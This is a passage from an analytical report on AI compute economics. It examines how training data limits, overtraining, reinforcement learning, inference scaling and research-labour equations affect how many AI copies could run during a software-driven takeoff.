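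For exponents in this range, a hundred times more compute implies 7 to 12 times more data. The uncertainty grows with the size of the extrapolation. Llama 3.1 405B used roughly 9,000 times more compute than the largest Farseer run used for fitting, which took about 4 × 10^21 FLOP. Over a ten-thousandfold increase, the same exponents imply 50 to 140 times more data (own arithmetic).

### Overtraining

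All these laws find the cheapest way to *train* a model of a given quality. A company that expects many customers also has to pay for running it. If the company expects to process I tokens, its total cost is about

6ND + 2NI

A smaller model reduces both terms, but it needs more text to reach the same quality. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) calculates the cheapest combination of model size and training text, and concludes that a developer expecting about a billion requests should train a smaller model for longer than Chinchilla's rule suggests. The team also trained 47 models and found that quality kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter.

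Under the corrected formula from Besiroglu and colleagues, a model half the size of Chinchilla would need about 2.6 times as much text and 30% more training compute to reach the same loss. It would use half as much compute per token at inference, so the savings would offset the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens. A model a quarter of the size would need 21 times the text and more than five times the training compute (own arithmetic). Even these figures may be too low, because Sardana's group found that scaling laws fitted at ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters overestimate how much extra tokens help at extreme ratios.

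In the half-size example, the asymmetry rises 2.6-fold with hardly any increase in training compute. A forecast that assumes Chinchilla's ratio would leave out this rise.

Developers have increasingly overtrained their models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that tokens per active parameter in models with published weights grew by a factor of 3.1 a year from 2022, and that by August 2025 recent models had about 20 times Chinchilla's ratio. The asymmetry hasn't grown at that rate, because the ratio rises when developers use fewer active parameters as well as when they train on more tokens. The table splits the change between several pairs of models into these two causes. The figures come from Epoch AI and the developers, and the split is this report's own calculation.

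| Change of model | Rise in tokens per active parameter | From more data | From fewer active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (2022) to DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 20 times | 11 times | 1.9 times |
| GLM-130B (2022) to GLM-4.5 (2025) | 230 times | 58 times | 4.1 times |
| Qwen-72B (2023) to Qwen2.5-72B (2024) | 5.9 times | 6 times | none |
| Qwen2.5-72B (2024) to Qwen3-235B (2025) | 6.6 times | 2 times | 3.3 times |
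| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) to V4-Pro (2026) | 1.7 times | 2.2 times | none (32% more parameters) |

Alibaba's Qwen models show the difference most clearly. The ratio rose about sixfold in each of two steps. In the first, Alibaba used six times as much text, so the asymmetry also rose sixfold. In the second, it switched to a mixture-of-experts design with 22 billion active parameters, and the asymmetry only doubled.

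### Will training data stop growing?

A commenter under Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argued in 2022 that the asymmetry would soon level off. GPT-3 had already used a significant part of the text on the internet. The commenter thought more thorough web crawls might find up to 10 times more, and private emails and documents might add another factor of 10 to 100, so training data could grow by a factor of at most 100 to 1,000. Compute could grow much more, by a factor of 10 to 100 from higher spending and perhaps another 1,000 from better chips by 2036. Once the text ran out, developers would have to spend their extra compute on larger models. The number of AI systems would therefore rise quickly for a few years and then stay about the same, while the quality of their work slowly improved.

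Starting from GPT-3's 0.3 trillion tokens, this puts the ceiling at 30 to 300 trillion tokens. If training takes 100 days and each copy works at 50 tokens per second, that is enough for 200,000 to 2 million copies (own arithmetic). If the commenter is right, the 2023 claim holds only until developers reach the ceiling.

Published token counts allow a partial test:

| Model | Released | Training tokens | Compared with GPT-3 |
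|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 0.3 trillion | 1 |
| Gopher | 2021 | 0.3 trillion | 1 |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 1.4 trillion | 5 |
| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 3.5 trillion | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 15.6 trillion | 52 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 14.8 trillion | 49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 40 trillion | 133 |
| Qwen3-235B | May 2025 | 36 trillion | 120 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 trillion | 52 |
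| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 28.5 trillion | 95 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion | 110 |

Training datasets have stopped growing before. They stayed near 0.3 trillion tokens from 2020 to early 2022 because developers were following Kaplan's rule, and they jumped in size as soon as developers had a reason to use more data. Several large models from 2024 to mid-2025 used close to 15 trillion tokens. This plateau resembles the predicted ceiling, but 15 trillion wasn't a hard limit, since Meta and Alibaba had already used more than twice as much by May 2025, and DeepSeek did so in 2026.

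Growth has slowed, though. The amount of data grew by a factor of about 2.6 a year between GPT-3 and Llama 3.1, but only about 1.5 a year from there to V4-Pro (own arithmetic). None of the later models in the table used more than Llama 4 Scout's 40 trillion tokens. Ordinary web text may also be scarcer than these totals suggest, because some of the tokens come from other sources. Alibaba's 36 trillion cover 119 languages, and Moonshot doubled Kimi K2's total to about 30 trillion in January 2026 by adding a mixture of images and text. A token's source doesn't matter for the asymmetry, as long as the model has to process it. The companies with the most advanced closed models don't publish their totals, which may already be well above or below these figures.

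The lower end of the commenter's range was too low, since developers have passed 30 trillion tokens and the asymmetry has kept growing. The upper end, 300 trillion tokens, is still nine times V4-Pro's total.

How soon developers need 300 trillion training tokens depends on how much they overtrain. At Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, a model would need that many at about 3 × 10^28 FLOP, some 2,800 times V4-Pro's training compute. At V4-Pro's ratio of about 670 tokens per active parameter, a model would need them at 8 × 10^26 FLOP, about 80 times V4-Pro's compute (own arithmetic). Overtraining therefore makes the asymmetry larger today but uses up the remaining data sooner. After that, developers who wanted to use more compute would have to make their models larger again, which would lower the ratio of tokens to parameters.

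Karnofsky's example of a 10^30 FLOP training run would need about 1,800 trillion tokens to be compute-optimal, far more than the 300 trillion available. With only 300 trillion, the same compute would train a model six times larger, so the cluster could run only a sixth as many copies (own arithmetic).

### Repeated text

A token counts towards D every time the model processes it in training. Training on the same text four times instead of once takes four times as much processing and makes the asymmetry four times larger. A shortage of text therefore limits the number of copies only if repetition stops being useful. The 2022 commenter recognised this, but gave only a 30% chance that repeated passes or synthetic data would make a big difference.

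*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) measured the value of repeating training data by training about 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. Up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as the same amount of new text. Further passes helped less and less, and eventually not at all. If this also holds for much larger models, the commenter's ceiling rises to between 120 and 1,200 trillion tokens (own arithmetic).

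A developer who is short of text can spend extra compute on more passes over the data or on more parameters, but only more passes raise the number of copies. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), a survey of this research, recommends adding passes first, until the gains level off. If developers followed that advice, the asymmetry would keep growing for a while after new text ran out. Most don't seem to have needed extra passes yet, since nearly all the models in Epoch AI's list with a known number of passes went through their data about once.

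*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) examines how a developer could train models on a fixed amount of text with unlimited compute. The experiments used only 200 million tokens. Making more passes over the text and adding parameters in the usual way eventually made the models worse, because they fitted the training text too closely. The researchers prevented this by penalizing large parameter values about 30 times more strongly than usual. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Together, these methods could match the ordinary approach with about a fifth of the text.

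Averaging several models doesn't change the asymmetry, because it multiplies the compute for training and for running by the same number. But the researchers also distilled the group into a single model an eighth of its size, which kept 83% of the improvement from averaging. The compute that trained the group could then process about eight times as many tokens with the small model as with the group (own arithmetic). If this works at a larger scale, developers could turn extra training compute into extra copies even without more text. Whether it does is very uncertain, since V4-Pro trained on about 165,000 times as many tokens as the models in this experiment.

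### Synthetic text

Developers can also use one model to write or rephrase training text for another. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) extends Chinchilla's formula to cover both repeated and synthetic text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β

In this version, D is the amount of new text and D′ is the amount of repeated, rephrased or synthetic text. The coefficient η is the value of one such token compared with a new one, from 0 (worthless) to 1 (just as good). It depends on how the developer produced the extra text, the size of the model, the number of tokens per parameter and the ratio of extra text to new text.

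Suppose a developer has 30 trillion new tokens and adds 90 trillion rephrased ones, each teaching the model half as much as a new one. The model learns as much as it would from 75 trillion new tokens, but it has to process 120 trillion, so the asymmetry is 360 trillion tokens instead of 225 trillion (own arithmetic). For a given level of capability, tokens that teach the model less make the asymmetry larger, because the developer needs the compute to process more of them.

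Some developers already rely heavily on synthetic text. It made up about 40% of the training mix for Microsoft's Phi-4, which was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, and rewritten web pages made up another 15%. Arcee, an American company, generated more than 8 trillion tokens for Trinity Large, which was trained on 17 trillion. Generating the text can take relatively little compute. Nvidia used a model with 3 billion active parameters to produce 2.1 trillion tokens for Nemotron 3 Nano, which took about 2.4% as much compute as training Nano on its full 25 trillion tokens (own arithmetic).

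Someone who replied to the 2022 comment doubted that this could work, arguing that text generated by a program can't contain more information than the program itself, so a huge volume of it would only bias the model towards what little information was there. The French company Pleias came close to this extreme when it trained small models on 200 billion synthetic tokens generated from 50,000 Wikipedia articles, or about 4 million tokens per article (own arithmetic). The objection is weaker when a language model writes the text, because the model can add what it learned from its own training data. There may still be a limit to how far a developer can expand a given body of text, which would appear in the formula as a falling η.

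### Sample efficiency

Sample efficiency is how much a model learns from each token. Suppose a new training method lets models learn four times as much per token. If α and β are equal, a developer who wants a model as good as the old one would keep the same number of parameters and use a quarter of the text. Training compute and the asymmetry would both fall to a quarter of their previous values (own arithmetic). Each copy would take as much compute to run as before, so a developer who still had the old, larger cluster could run just as many copies, but one who had bought only the chips needed for the new training run could run a quarter as many.

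If the developer instead spent as much compute as before, it would do best to double the model's size and halve its data. The asymmetry would halve, and each copy would be more capable (own arithmetic). Better data can have a similar effect. Besiroglu and colleagues mention work by DeepSeek that found the best number of tokens per parameter was lower for higher-quality training text.

Developers can also use less text by making the model larger, since larger models learn more per token. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model twice Chinchilla's size would reach the same loss with 43% less text and 13% more compute. Even an infinitely large model would need about 13% of the original text (own arithmetic), so reducing text use much further would require better methods.

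People learn from far less text than V4-Pro did, which suggests how much less training data AI might need. Someone who read four words a second for 16 hours a day would get through about 2 billion tokens in 20 years, roughly 1/15,000 of what V4-Pro processed. If an AI could learn everything it needed from one 100-day pass over that much text, the cluster that trained it could run only about 16 copies at 50 tokens per second each (own arithmetic).

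A shortage of text gives developers a reason to improve sample efficiency, and they will have had more time to do so if powerful AI arrives later. This counts against the 2023 claim, because AI that arrives late may need less text than AI that arrives early, and the compute used to train it might then run fewer copies.

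## Adjusting for reasoning models and reinforcement learning

A count of copies treats every token as the same amount of useful work. That was a fair approximation for chatbots that answered straight away, but it fits reasoning models badly. These models, which became common after OpenAI announced o1 in 2024, write a long chain of thought before they answer, and each token of it takes as much compute as a token of the answer. For them it is better to count finished tasks. If a task takes L tokens, the compute that trained the model pays for

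tasks = 3D ÷ L

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, estimates the effect in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). His rough figures for a model of GPT-4's generation are 10 trillion training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer, so the training compute is enough to generate 30 billion answers. If the model writes 100 times as much to improve its answers, the same compute is enough for 300 million. The cluster can still run the same number of copies, about 69,000 if training took 100 days and each copy writes 50 tokens per second. But each copy now needs 33 minutes for an answer that used to take 20 seconds (own arithmetic).

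Developers can reserve the extra compute for hard tasks. Ord gives the example of using 1,000 times the normal amount on a deep maths problem and the normal amount on easier questions. If 1% of tasks get 1,000 times as many tokens, the average number of tokens per task rises about 11-fold, and the number of tasks that can be run on the same compute falls to about 9% of what it was (own arithmetic). The fall would be steeper for copies doing AI research if most of their tasks are hard.

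L can also rise because the tasks get bigger. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a post by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, separates this from using more compute on the same task. If a model uses ten times as many tokens on a job that would take a person ten times as long, the same compute completes a tenth as many tasks but replaces the same number of hours of human work. Redwood counts only a rise in cost *relative to human labour* as inference scaling. The post suggests that most progress in 2025 came from larger tasks completed at about the same fraction of human cost, with exceptions such as gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is a guess, since the post's graphs use invented data. A commenter suggests testing it by checking whether inference costs double faster than the length of the tasks that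 models can complete.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Developers teach models to reason partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes several attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The attempts are new text that D doesn't include.

Suppose the model generates R tokens in this stage and the developer trains on each of them once. Generating a token takes 2N FLOP, and training on it takes another 6N, as in pre-training. Each token therefore takes 8N FLOP, four times what the finished model needs to process one. The whole training run pays for

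(6ND + 8NR) ÷ 2N = 3D + 4R

tokens, or (3D + 4R) ÷ L tasks.

It is reasonable to assume that each token is used once. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the model changes with every update, so developers have to keep generating new attempts instead of reusing old ones. But a developer might discard some attempts without training on them. If it discarded half, the 4 would fall to 2.5. The 4 could also rise to 5 if developers add a pass through a reference model of the same size, which keeps the new model from drifting too far from the old one (own arithmetic for both adjusted figures). *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) includes this pass as an option in its calculation. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) also counts the compute for scoring the attempts,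 which the 4 leaves out and which can be considerable if a second model does the scoring.

The same amount of arithmetic can also take different amounts of chip time. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15–35% of their maximum speed in pre-training but only 5–20% in reinforcement learning, because generating text uses them less efficiently. At the midpoints of these ranges, a FLOP of reinforcement learning takes twice as much chip time as a FLOP of pre-training. If the finished model also runs at the lower efficiency, the chip time used for training would be enough for about 1.5D + 4R tokens (own arithmetic).

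In general, the asymmetry equals total training compute divided by 2N. Reinforcement learning increases the asymmetry by adding compute without adding parameters. But a developer who moved compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning and kept the model the same size would leave the asymmetry unchanged.

### Whether longer reasoning outweighs it

Reinforcement learning added little to the total training compute of the first reasoning models. Ord puts their training compute at something like 1.01 times that of the underlying model, while their chains of thought were about 30 times longer. Their training compute would therefore be enough to run only 3.4% as many tasks (own arithmetic). The Decoder reports that Nvidia used about 10^23 FLOP for the reasoning phase of Llama-Nemotron Ultra. That is 0.3% of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, the model Nvidia derived it from (own arithmetic).

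The proportion has since grown much larger in at least one case. The coding company Cursor says in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that it scaled reinforcement learning 20 times further than for the previous version, and that post-training took more compute than pre-training the base model. If nearly all of this was reinforcement learning of the kind described above, 4R was larger than 3D and the asymmetry more than doubled. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that, in tiny models, the best share of total compute for reinforcement learning rises with size, from about 20% at 50 million parameters to 28% at 680 million.

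The table compares the two effects by giving the number of tasks as a percentage of the number that the pre-training compute alone could run with short answers (own arithmetic).

| Reinforcement learning compute, relative to pre-training | Asymmetry in tokens | Tasks if L rises 10 times | Tasks if L rises 30 times | Tasks if L rises 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 times | 10% | 3.4% | 1% |
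| 39% (28% of the total) | 1.39 times | 14% | 4.6% | 1.4% |
| 100% | 2 times | 20% | 6.7% | 2% |
| 900% | 10 times | 100% | 33% | 10% |

To cancel a 30-fold rise in L, a developer would have to use 29 times as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, and no published figure is close to that. So when a model first gains an ability through long reasoning, the fall in tasks is probably much larger than the rise in tokens. The evidence is thin, though, because Cursor's announcement covers only one model and Ord's 30-fold figure describes the change from ordinary models to the first reasoning models. Later increases in L may have been smaller, or may reflect larger tasks, as Redwood suspects.

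### Exchanging training compute for inference compute

Long reasoning is one of several ways to improve a model's performance by using more compute each time it runs. In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) measured how far developers could increase training compute and reduce inference compute, or the reverse, while keeping performance the same. The table shows the widest range they found for each technique, converted from powers of ten.

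| Technique | Range in training compute | Range in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the balance of data and model size | 16 times | 5 times |
| Tree search in board games | 40 times | 40 times |
| Pruning | about 10 times | about 10 times |
| Repeated sampling, answers cheap to check | 1,000 times | 1 million times |
| Repeated sampling, answers costly to check | 10 times | 28 times |
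| Chain of thought | not measured | not measured |

The first row is overtraining. In tree search, a game-playing program looks ahead through possible moves, and looking further ahead can make up for less training. Villalobos and Atkinson tested this on the board game Hex and found that near perfect play, more search no longer makes up for less training, and the program needs both. In pruning, the developer removes the parameters with the smallest values, retrains the model, and repeats. Removing 20% per round until a tenth remain takes about 4.5 times the original training compute.

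Repeated sampling means generating many answers and keeping the best. For programs and formal proofs, it keeps helping up to enormous numbers of attempts because a computer can easily check each one, but Villalobos and Atkinson don't expect many economically important tasks to be so easy to check. Even where many attempts help, the test score may exaggerate the benefit. Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, points out that many studies count a question as solved if any of, say, 100 answers is correct. A user who receives one answer benefits only if the system can pick out the right one. Combining techniques helps, but they often work in similar ways, so Villalobos and Atkinson expect total savings of around 100 to 1,000 times at most.

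These exchanges change the asymmetry by altering both the training compute and the compute per task. Suppose a developer uses repeated sampling with resource-intensive checking to cut training compute by a factor of 10, but needs 28 times more compute per task. The compute used for training would then be enough to run only 1/280 as many tasks. Overtraining across the full range in the first row would instead raise the number of tasks about 80-fold (own arithmetic). Villalobos and Atkinson inferred that companies would offer the public versions that are cheap to run, while much more capable and expensive versions would exist at a small scale. They suggested that a company might use the expensive versions to speed up its own AI research.

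### The asymmetry as a commercial choice

How far a company should go in either direction depends on how much it expects people to use the model. Erdil derives a rule for this in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, the source of the finding that labs should spend similar amounts on each. Let T be the training compute and I the compute for all the inference the company expects to run. Suppose it can raise training compute by β powers of ten, cut inference compute by α powers of ten, and end up with the same performance. A step of size t in this direction changes the total to

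10^(βt) × T + 10^(−αt) × I

If T and I already give the lowest total, a tiny step in either direction can't reduce it, so the rate of change at t = 0 must be zero. This requires βT = αI, which makes the share of compute for training

T ÷ (T + I) = α ÷ (α + β)

When one power of ten of training buys one power of ten of inference, the best split is half and half.

Erdil's example has a better tradeoff, in which ten times as much training cuts the inference needed by a factor of 100 (β = 1, α = 2). The company has 300 zettaFLOP, or 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and splits it into 150 for training and 150 for inference. Raising training by a tenth of an order of magnitude brings it to about 189, and inference falls by two tenths of an order of magnitude, to about 95. Performance stays the same, but the total is now only about 283. Under the rule, two thirds of the compute should go to training, so the company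 should use 200 for training and 100 for inference. The same change from there would raise the total to about 315.

The split isn't very sensitive to the exchange rate. One kind of spending would be ten times the other only if α were ten times β or the reverse, and Erdil sees no evidence that the exchange rate is that lopsided. OpenAI's figures roughly fitted an even split. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or about 36 trillion a year, which is close to the asymmetry of 30 trillion for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens.

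This result implies that the asymmetry depends on expected demand. If the exchange is one for one, the company should use as much compute for training as for all the tasks it expects to run, so the training compute would be enough to run that many tasks. If the company then expects 100 times as many tasks, it can provide the same performance with the least total compute by using ten times as much for training and a tenth as much for each task. The training compute would then be enough to run 100 times as many tasks (own arithmetic). Two models could therefore be equally good at AI research but differ greatly in how many copies their training compute could run, because one company trained its model for a mass market and the other for a small group of its own researchers.

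Real companies will depart from the rule. Erdil notes that they can't predict demand exactly, that memory bandwidth may limit inference more than training, and that compute bought later is cheaper. Extra training compute could also stop reducing the compute needed for inference, in which case a company with enough customers would use most of its compute on inference.

In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of calculation to choose model size, training data and the number of attempts per question together. They limited training compute (6ND) and inference compute (2Nk, where k is the number of attempts) separately, so a smaller model can make more attempts within the same inference limit. After fitting their formulas to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, they concluded that the best model is much smaller,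 and trained on far more text, than Chinchilla's rule suggests.

They then trained such models to test the prediction. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a heavily overtrained model with 37 million parameters succeeded on 49.9% of questions, compared with 27.3% for the best model trained in the ordinary proportions, which had 455 million parameters. Both models used the same training compute and the same inference compute per question. The small model was trained on about 12 times as much text, which made its asymmetry 12 times larger in tokens. But it also made about 27 attempts per question, compared with two for the larger model, so an amount of inference compute equal to the training compute would cover the same number of questions with either model (own arithmetic). The extra tokens improved the results without increasing that number.

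All eight tests in the experiment were simple, and a question counted as solved if any attempt was correct, the practice Emadi warns about. After further training on the tasks, the small, overtrained models still did better, although the optimal amount of overtraining under the formulas was then somewhat lower. It is unknown whether this result holds for models thousands of times larger, on problems whose answers are hard to check.

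### How long the extra cost lasts

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord argues that long reasoning will remain expensive. By his estimate, a developer needs 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute to get the improvement that 100 times more inference compute provides. In two graphs he compared from OpenAI's announcement of o1, 100 times more inference compute raised the score on the AIME mathematics competition from about 20% to about 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Companies could afford huge increases in reinforcement learning while it was a tiny part of the budget. Once it uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the whole training cost by 5.5 (own arithmetic). Ord concludes that most further gains from this approach will need longer reasoning, which the company has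 to pay for every time someone uses the model.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer outputs useful, and that having more customers doesn't spread inference costs as it does training costs. But it disputes how long the burden lasts, because the price of any given level of ability falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold, equivalent to about fivefold over a full year (own arithmetic). Epoch AI estimates that prices fall "very roughly" 5 to 10 times a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

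*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also found that the price of a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. It used some of Epoch AI's data, so it isn't fully independent confirmation. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small distilled models, which tend to be more brittle in other work, and that a model may need to be above a certain size to be a good general agent.

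Epoch AI also doubts the figure of 10,000. The o1 graphs have few points and no numbers on their horizontal axes. In a smaller study of reinforcement learning, changing the method more than doubled the slope of improvement. OpenAI had little reason to use reinforcement learning compute efficiently when it was a small part of the total, so later methods are probably better.

Ord describes the cost of the newest abilities, while Epoch AI describes how the cost of an existing ability changes. Both could be right, because the best AI could always be expensive while last year's best is always cheap. The important cost for takeoff is that of a fixed ability, being good enough to do AI research, so Epoch AI's trend is more relevant once AI has reached that level. But prices depend on the price of chips as well as the compute used per task, so they also fall when chips get cheaper and can rise when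 chips are scarce. Epoch AI warned in May 2026 that a compute shortage was likely if demand kept growing as it had, which would make the best models more expensive to use for long tasks even as smaller models caught up.

### A small workforce at first

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated what such costs would do to the first AI workforce in *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*. Earlier estimates, including Karnofsky's, had put the number of human equivalents in the tens or hundreds of millions when AI first outperforms top experts. Greenblatt supposed instead that the first AI to do so costs ten times as much as a person for the same work. His calculation has four steps:

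1. OpenAI was spending about $5 billion a year on compute, or $570,000 an hour. Tripling that every year for three years gives about $15 million an hour.
2. At $300 an hour, the same money would pay for 50,000 human experts.
3. AI that costs ten times as much reduces this to 5,000 working at any moment.
4. AI can work about four hours for every hour in a human working week, which makes it equivalent to 20,000 people.

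This calculation starts from a company's budget, so it doesn't involve training data. The result is inversely proportional to the assumed cost. If AI cost the same as a person, the workforce would be 200,000, and at a hundredth of human cost it would be 20 million (own arithmetic). An October 2026 report in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents based on the best models. That estimate covers the whole industry's chips and counts any running agent, however well it works, so it doesn't contradict Greenblatt's figure for top experts at one company.

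Greenblatt expects the number to grow fast. OpenAI trained GPT-4o mini about a year and a half after GPT-4. It cost about a hundredth as much and was perhaps as capable overall, so the cost fell by a factor of roughly 20 per year. He calls this a striking example that probably included easy improvements, but he thinks AI research will be moving faster by then. If the cost fell by a factor of 50 per year, 20,000 would become a million in one year.

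When a commenter asked how long the shortage would last, he answered that three months or less was plausible. Growth of 50 times a year would bring only about 53,000 human equivalents in three months (own arithmetic), so costs would have to fall much faster for the shortage to end that soon. He also thinks a company might run few of the expensive AIs if a larger number of weaker ones achieved more. By the time expert-level AI is cheap, he expects there to be a small supply of AI considerably better than any human expert.

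### Whether this slows takeoff

Ord argues that inference scaling would reduce the initial impact of human-level AI. If the first such systems cost more than human workers, companies couldn't profitably deploy them everywhere and use the revenue to rent chips for more. Safety researchers could study the systems, and governments could see them demonstrated, before they transformed the economy.

Expensive AI may also arrive earlier, which is a difficulty for this argument. In his Forethought essay, Ord suggests as a rule of thumb that each order of magnitude of inference compute is worth about 0.7 orders of magnitude of pre-training compute, so 100 times more inference is worth about 25 times more pre-training. With Chinchilla's even split, 25 times more pre-training would produce a model five times larger, which uses five times the original compute per task. The inference route uses 100 times,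 so it completes only a twentieth as many tasks on the same chips. But pre-training compute grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024, and at that rate the larger model would take two years to arrive. In that time, Epoch AI's trend would make the inference route 25 to 100 times cheaper. Excluding the part due to cheaper chips, which Greenblatt puts at 1.5 times a year, leaves a reduction of 11 to 44 times. That would bring the inference route's compute per task down from 100 times the original to between two and nine times (own arithmetic).

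The two routes would then have roughly similar workforces at the end of those two years, but the inference route would already have had a small, expensive workforce doing research in the meantime. Two years of better software would also have made the larger model cheaper or brought it forward, so the comparison favors the inference route too much in that respect. In the other direction, Ord thinks pre-training had slowed by 2025, in which case waiting for the larger model would have taken longer than two years.

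A smaller first workforce therefore slows the first months of takeoff but does little to limit its later speed. *An illustrative model* measures takeoff by its maximum speed, which a slow start doesn't necessarily lower. The early copies could also shorten the slow period by working to reduce their own running costs. Twenty thousand human equivalents is far fewer than Karnofsky's hundreds of millions, but probably more top researchers than any AI company employs.

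Developers may also find ways to train models to match the results of long reasoning with less inference. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. DeepMind had the program search through possible moves, trained it to predict what the search would choose, and then repeated the process with the improved version. After 40 days it had a rating of 3,055 without any search, about the level of a human professional, and 5,185 with search. If the same method worked for language models, developers would use more inference during training and need less for each task. R would rise and L would fall, and both changes would increase the number of tasks that the training compute could run. Ord thinks this could bring transformative AI forward, though he stresses that the method might stop working early or take too long at each step.

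The case for a slower takeoff is strongest when AI arrives soon. Greenblatt limits his argument to short timelines, in which compute might be scarce. A company with fewer chips has to choose between running a few expert-level AIs and many weaker ones. This supports the 2023 claim regardless of the amount of training data, but only while the first systems stay expensive.

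## Converting copies into research progress

Greenblatt's 20,000 human equivalents would affect the speed of takeoff only through the research they got done, and ten times as many would probably not get ten times as much done. Economists have a standard equation for this conversion, which goes back to a 1995 model of innovation by Charles Jones. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. With S for software efficiency, it is

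dS/dt = L^λ × S^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which software efficiency improves. L is research labour, which can come from people or from copies of an AI. The exponent λ is the penalty for working in parallel, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. (This β has nothing to do with the one in the scaling laws.) Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate:

growth rate = L^λ ÷ S^β

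If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. λ is usually lower, because researchers duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. With λ = 0.5, which the 2023 post assumes, ten times as many copies give about 3.2 times the initial speed. With λ = 0.3, they give about twice the initial speed (own arithmetic).

The S^β term slows progress as software improves. With β = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes a workforce of constant size about 1.4 times as long as the one before (own arithmetic). In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort.

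### Starting speed and later acceleration

Once AI does the research, better software also enlarges the workforce, because the same chips can run more copies. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the number of copies as

L = S × K ÷ c

K is the compute available for running copies, and c is the compute that one copy needs when S is 1. Putting this into the growth rate gives

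growth rate = (K ÷ c)^λ × S^(λ−β)

Progress accelerates if λ/β is above 1, because each improvement in software then adds more research than the growing difficulty of new ideas takes away. If λ/β is below 1, progress slows down. With λ = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes 7% less time than the last if β = 0.4, and 7% more if β = 0.6 (own arithmetic).

The starting number of copies, K ÷ c, doesn't affect that test. It multiplies the growth rate by the same amount at every level of S, so if λ is 0.5, ten times more copies would make the process 3.2 times faster, whether it is speeding up or slowing down. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, find the same in their simulations, where doubling the initial speed also doubles the maximum speed. This supports the 2023 claim, because the post measures takeoff by its maximum speed.

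The feedback can increase the number of copies while reducing the asymmetry. Suppose a new training method halves the compute needed for a given capability. If the saving is split evenly between model size and data, both fall by a factor of 1.4. A cluster of fixed size can then run 1.4 times as many copies, but the compute used for the new training run would generate 1.4 times fewer tokens if used for inference (own arithmetic). After takeoff begins, the chip stock is therefore a better guide to the size of the workforce than the latest model's training data.

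### Train once, deploy many

More chips can also improve the copies. Epoch AI argues that AI's "train-once-deploy-many" property gives it increasing returns to scale. A company with twice the chips can run twice as many copies and train a better model for all of them.

The argument needs two assumptions. With a given model, twice the inference compute I produces twice the output. And a company can cut training compute T by some factor x and keep output the same by raising inference compute by a factor of x^c. Together they imply that

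output is proportional to I × T^c

Epoch AI's earlier work on exchanging training for inference suggests that c is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. If c is 1, doubling both training and inference compute would quadruple output.

The first assumption is too generous for research because it leaves out the parallel-work penalty. If the fourfold output counts as fourfold research labour, research goes twice as fast at λ = 0.5, compared with 1.4 times as fast from doubling the copies alone (own arithmetic). The exchange also works only over a limited range, and for any particular task, more training probably stops helping at some point.

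These returns make little difference to how an early takeoff compares with a late one when each begins. In both cases, AI has just become good enough to do the research, so the copies are about equally capable and only their number differs. The returns matter later, as the company adds chips.

### Experiments need the same chips

So far the equation has treated labour as the only input, but research also needs experiments, which use the same chips as the copies. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the other 90% to experiments.

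Davidson and Houlden include experiments by replacing L with research input R:

R = L^α × E^(1−α)

E is compute for experiments, and α is the weight of labour, which they set at 0.5. A company with a fixed number of chips would then do best to use half for copies and half for experiments, so it would run half as many copies as the earlier calculation allows (own arithmetic). This applies equally to an early and a late takeoff.

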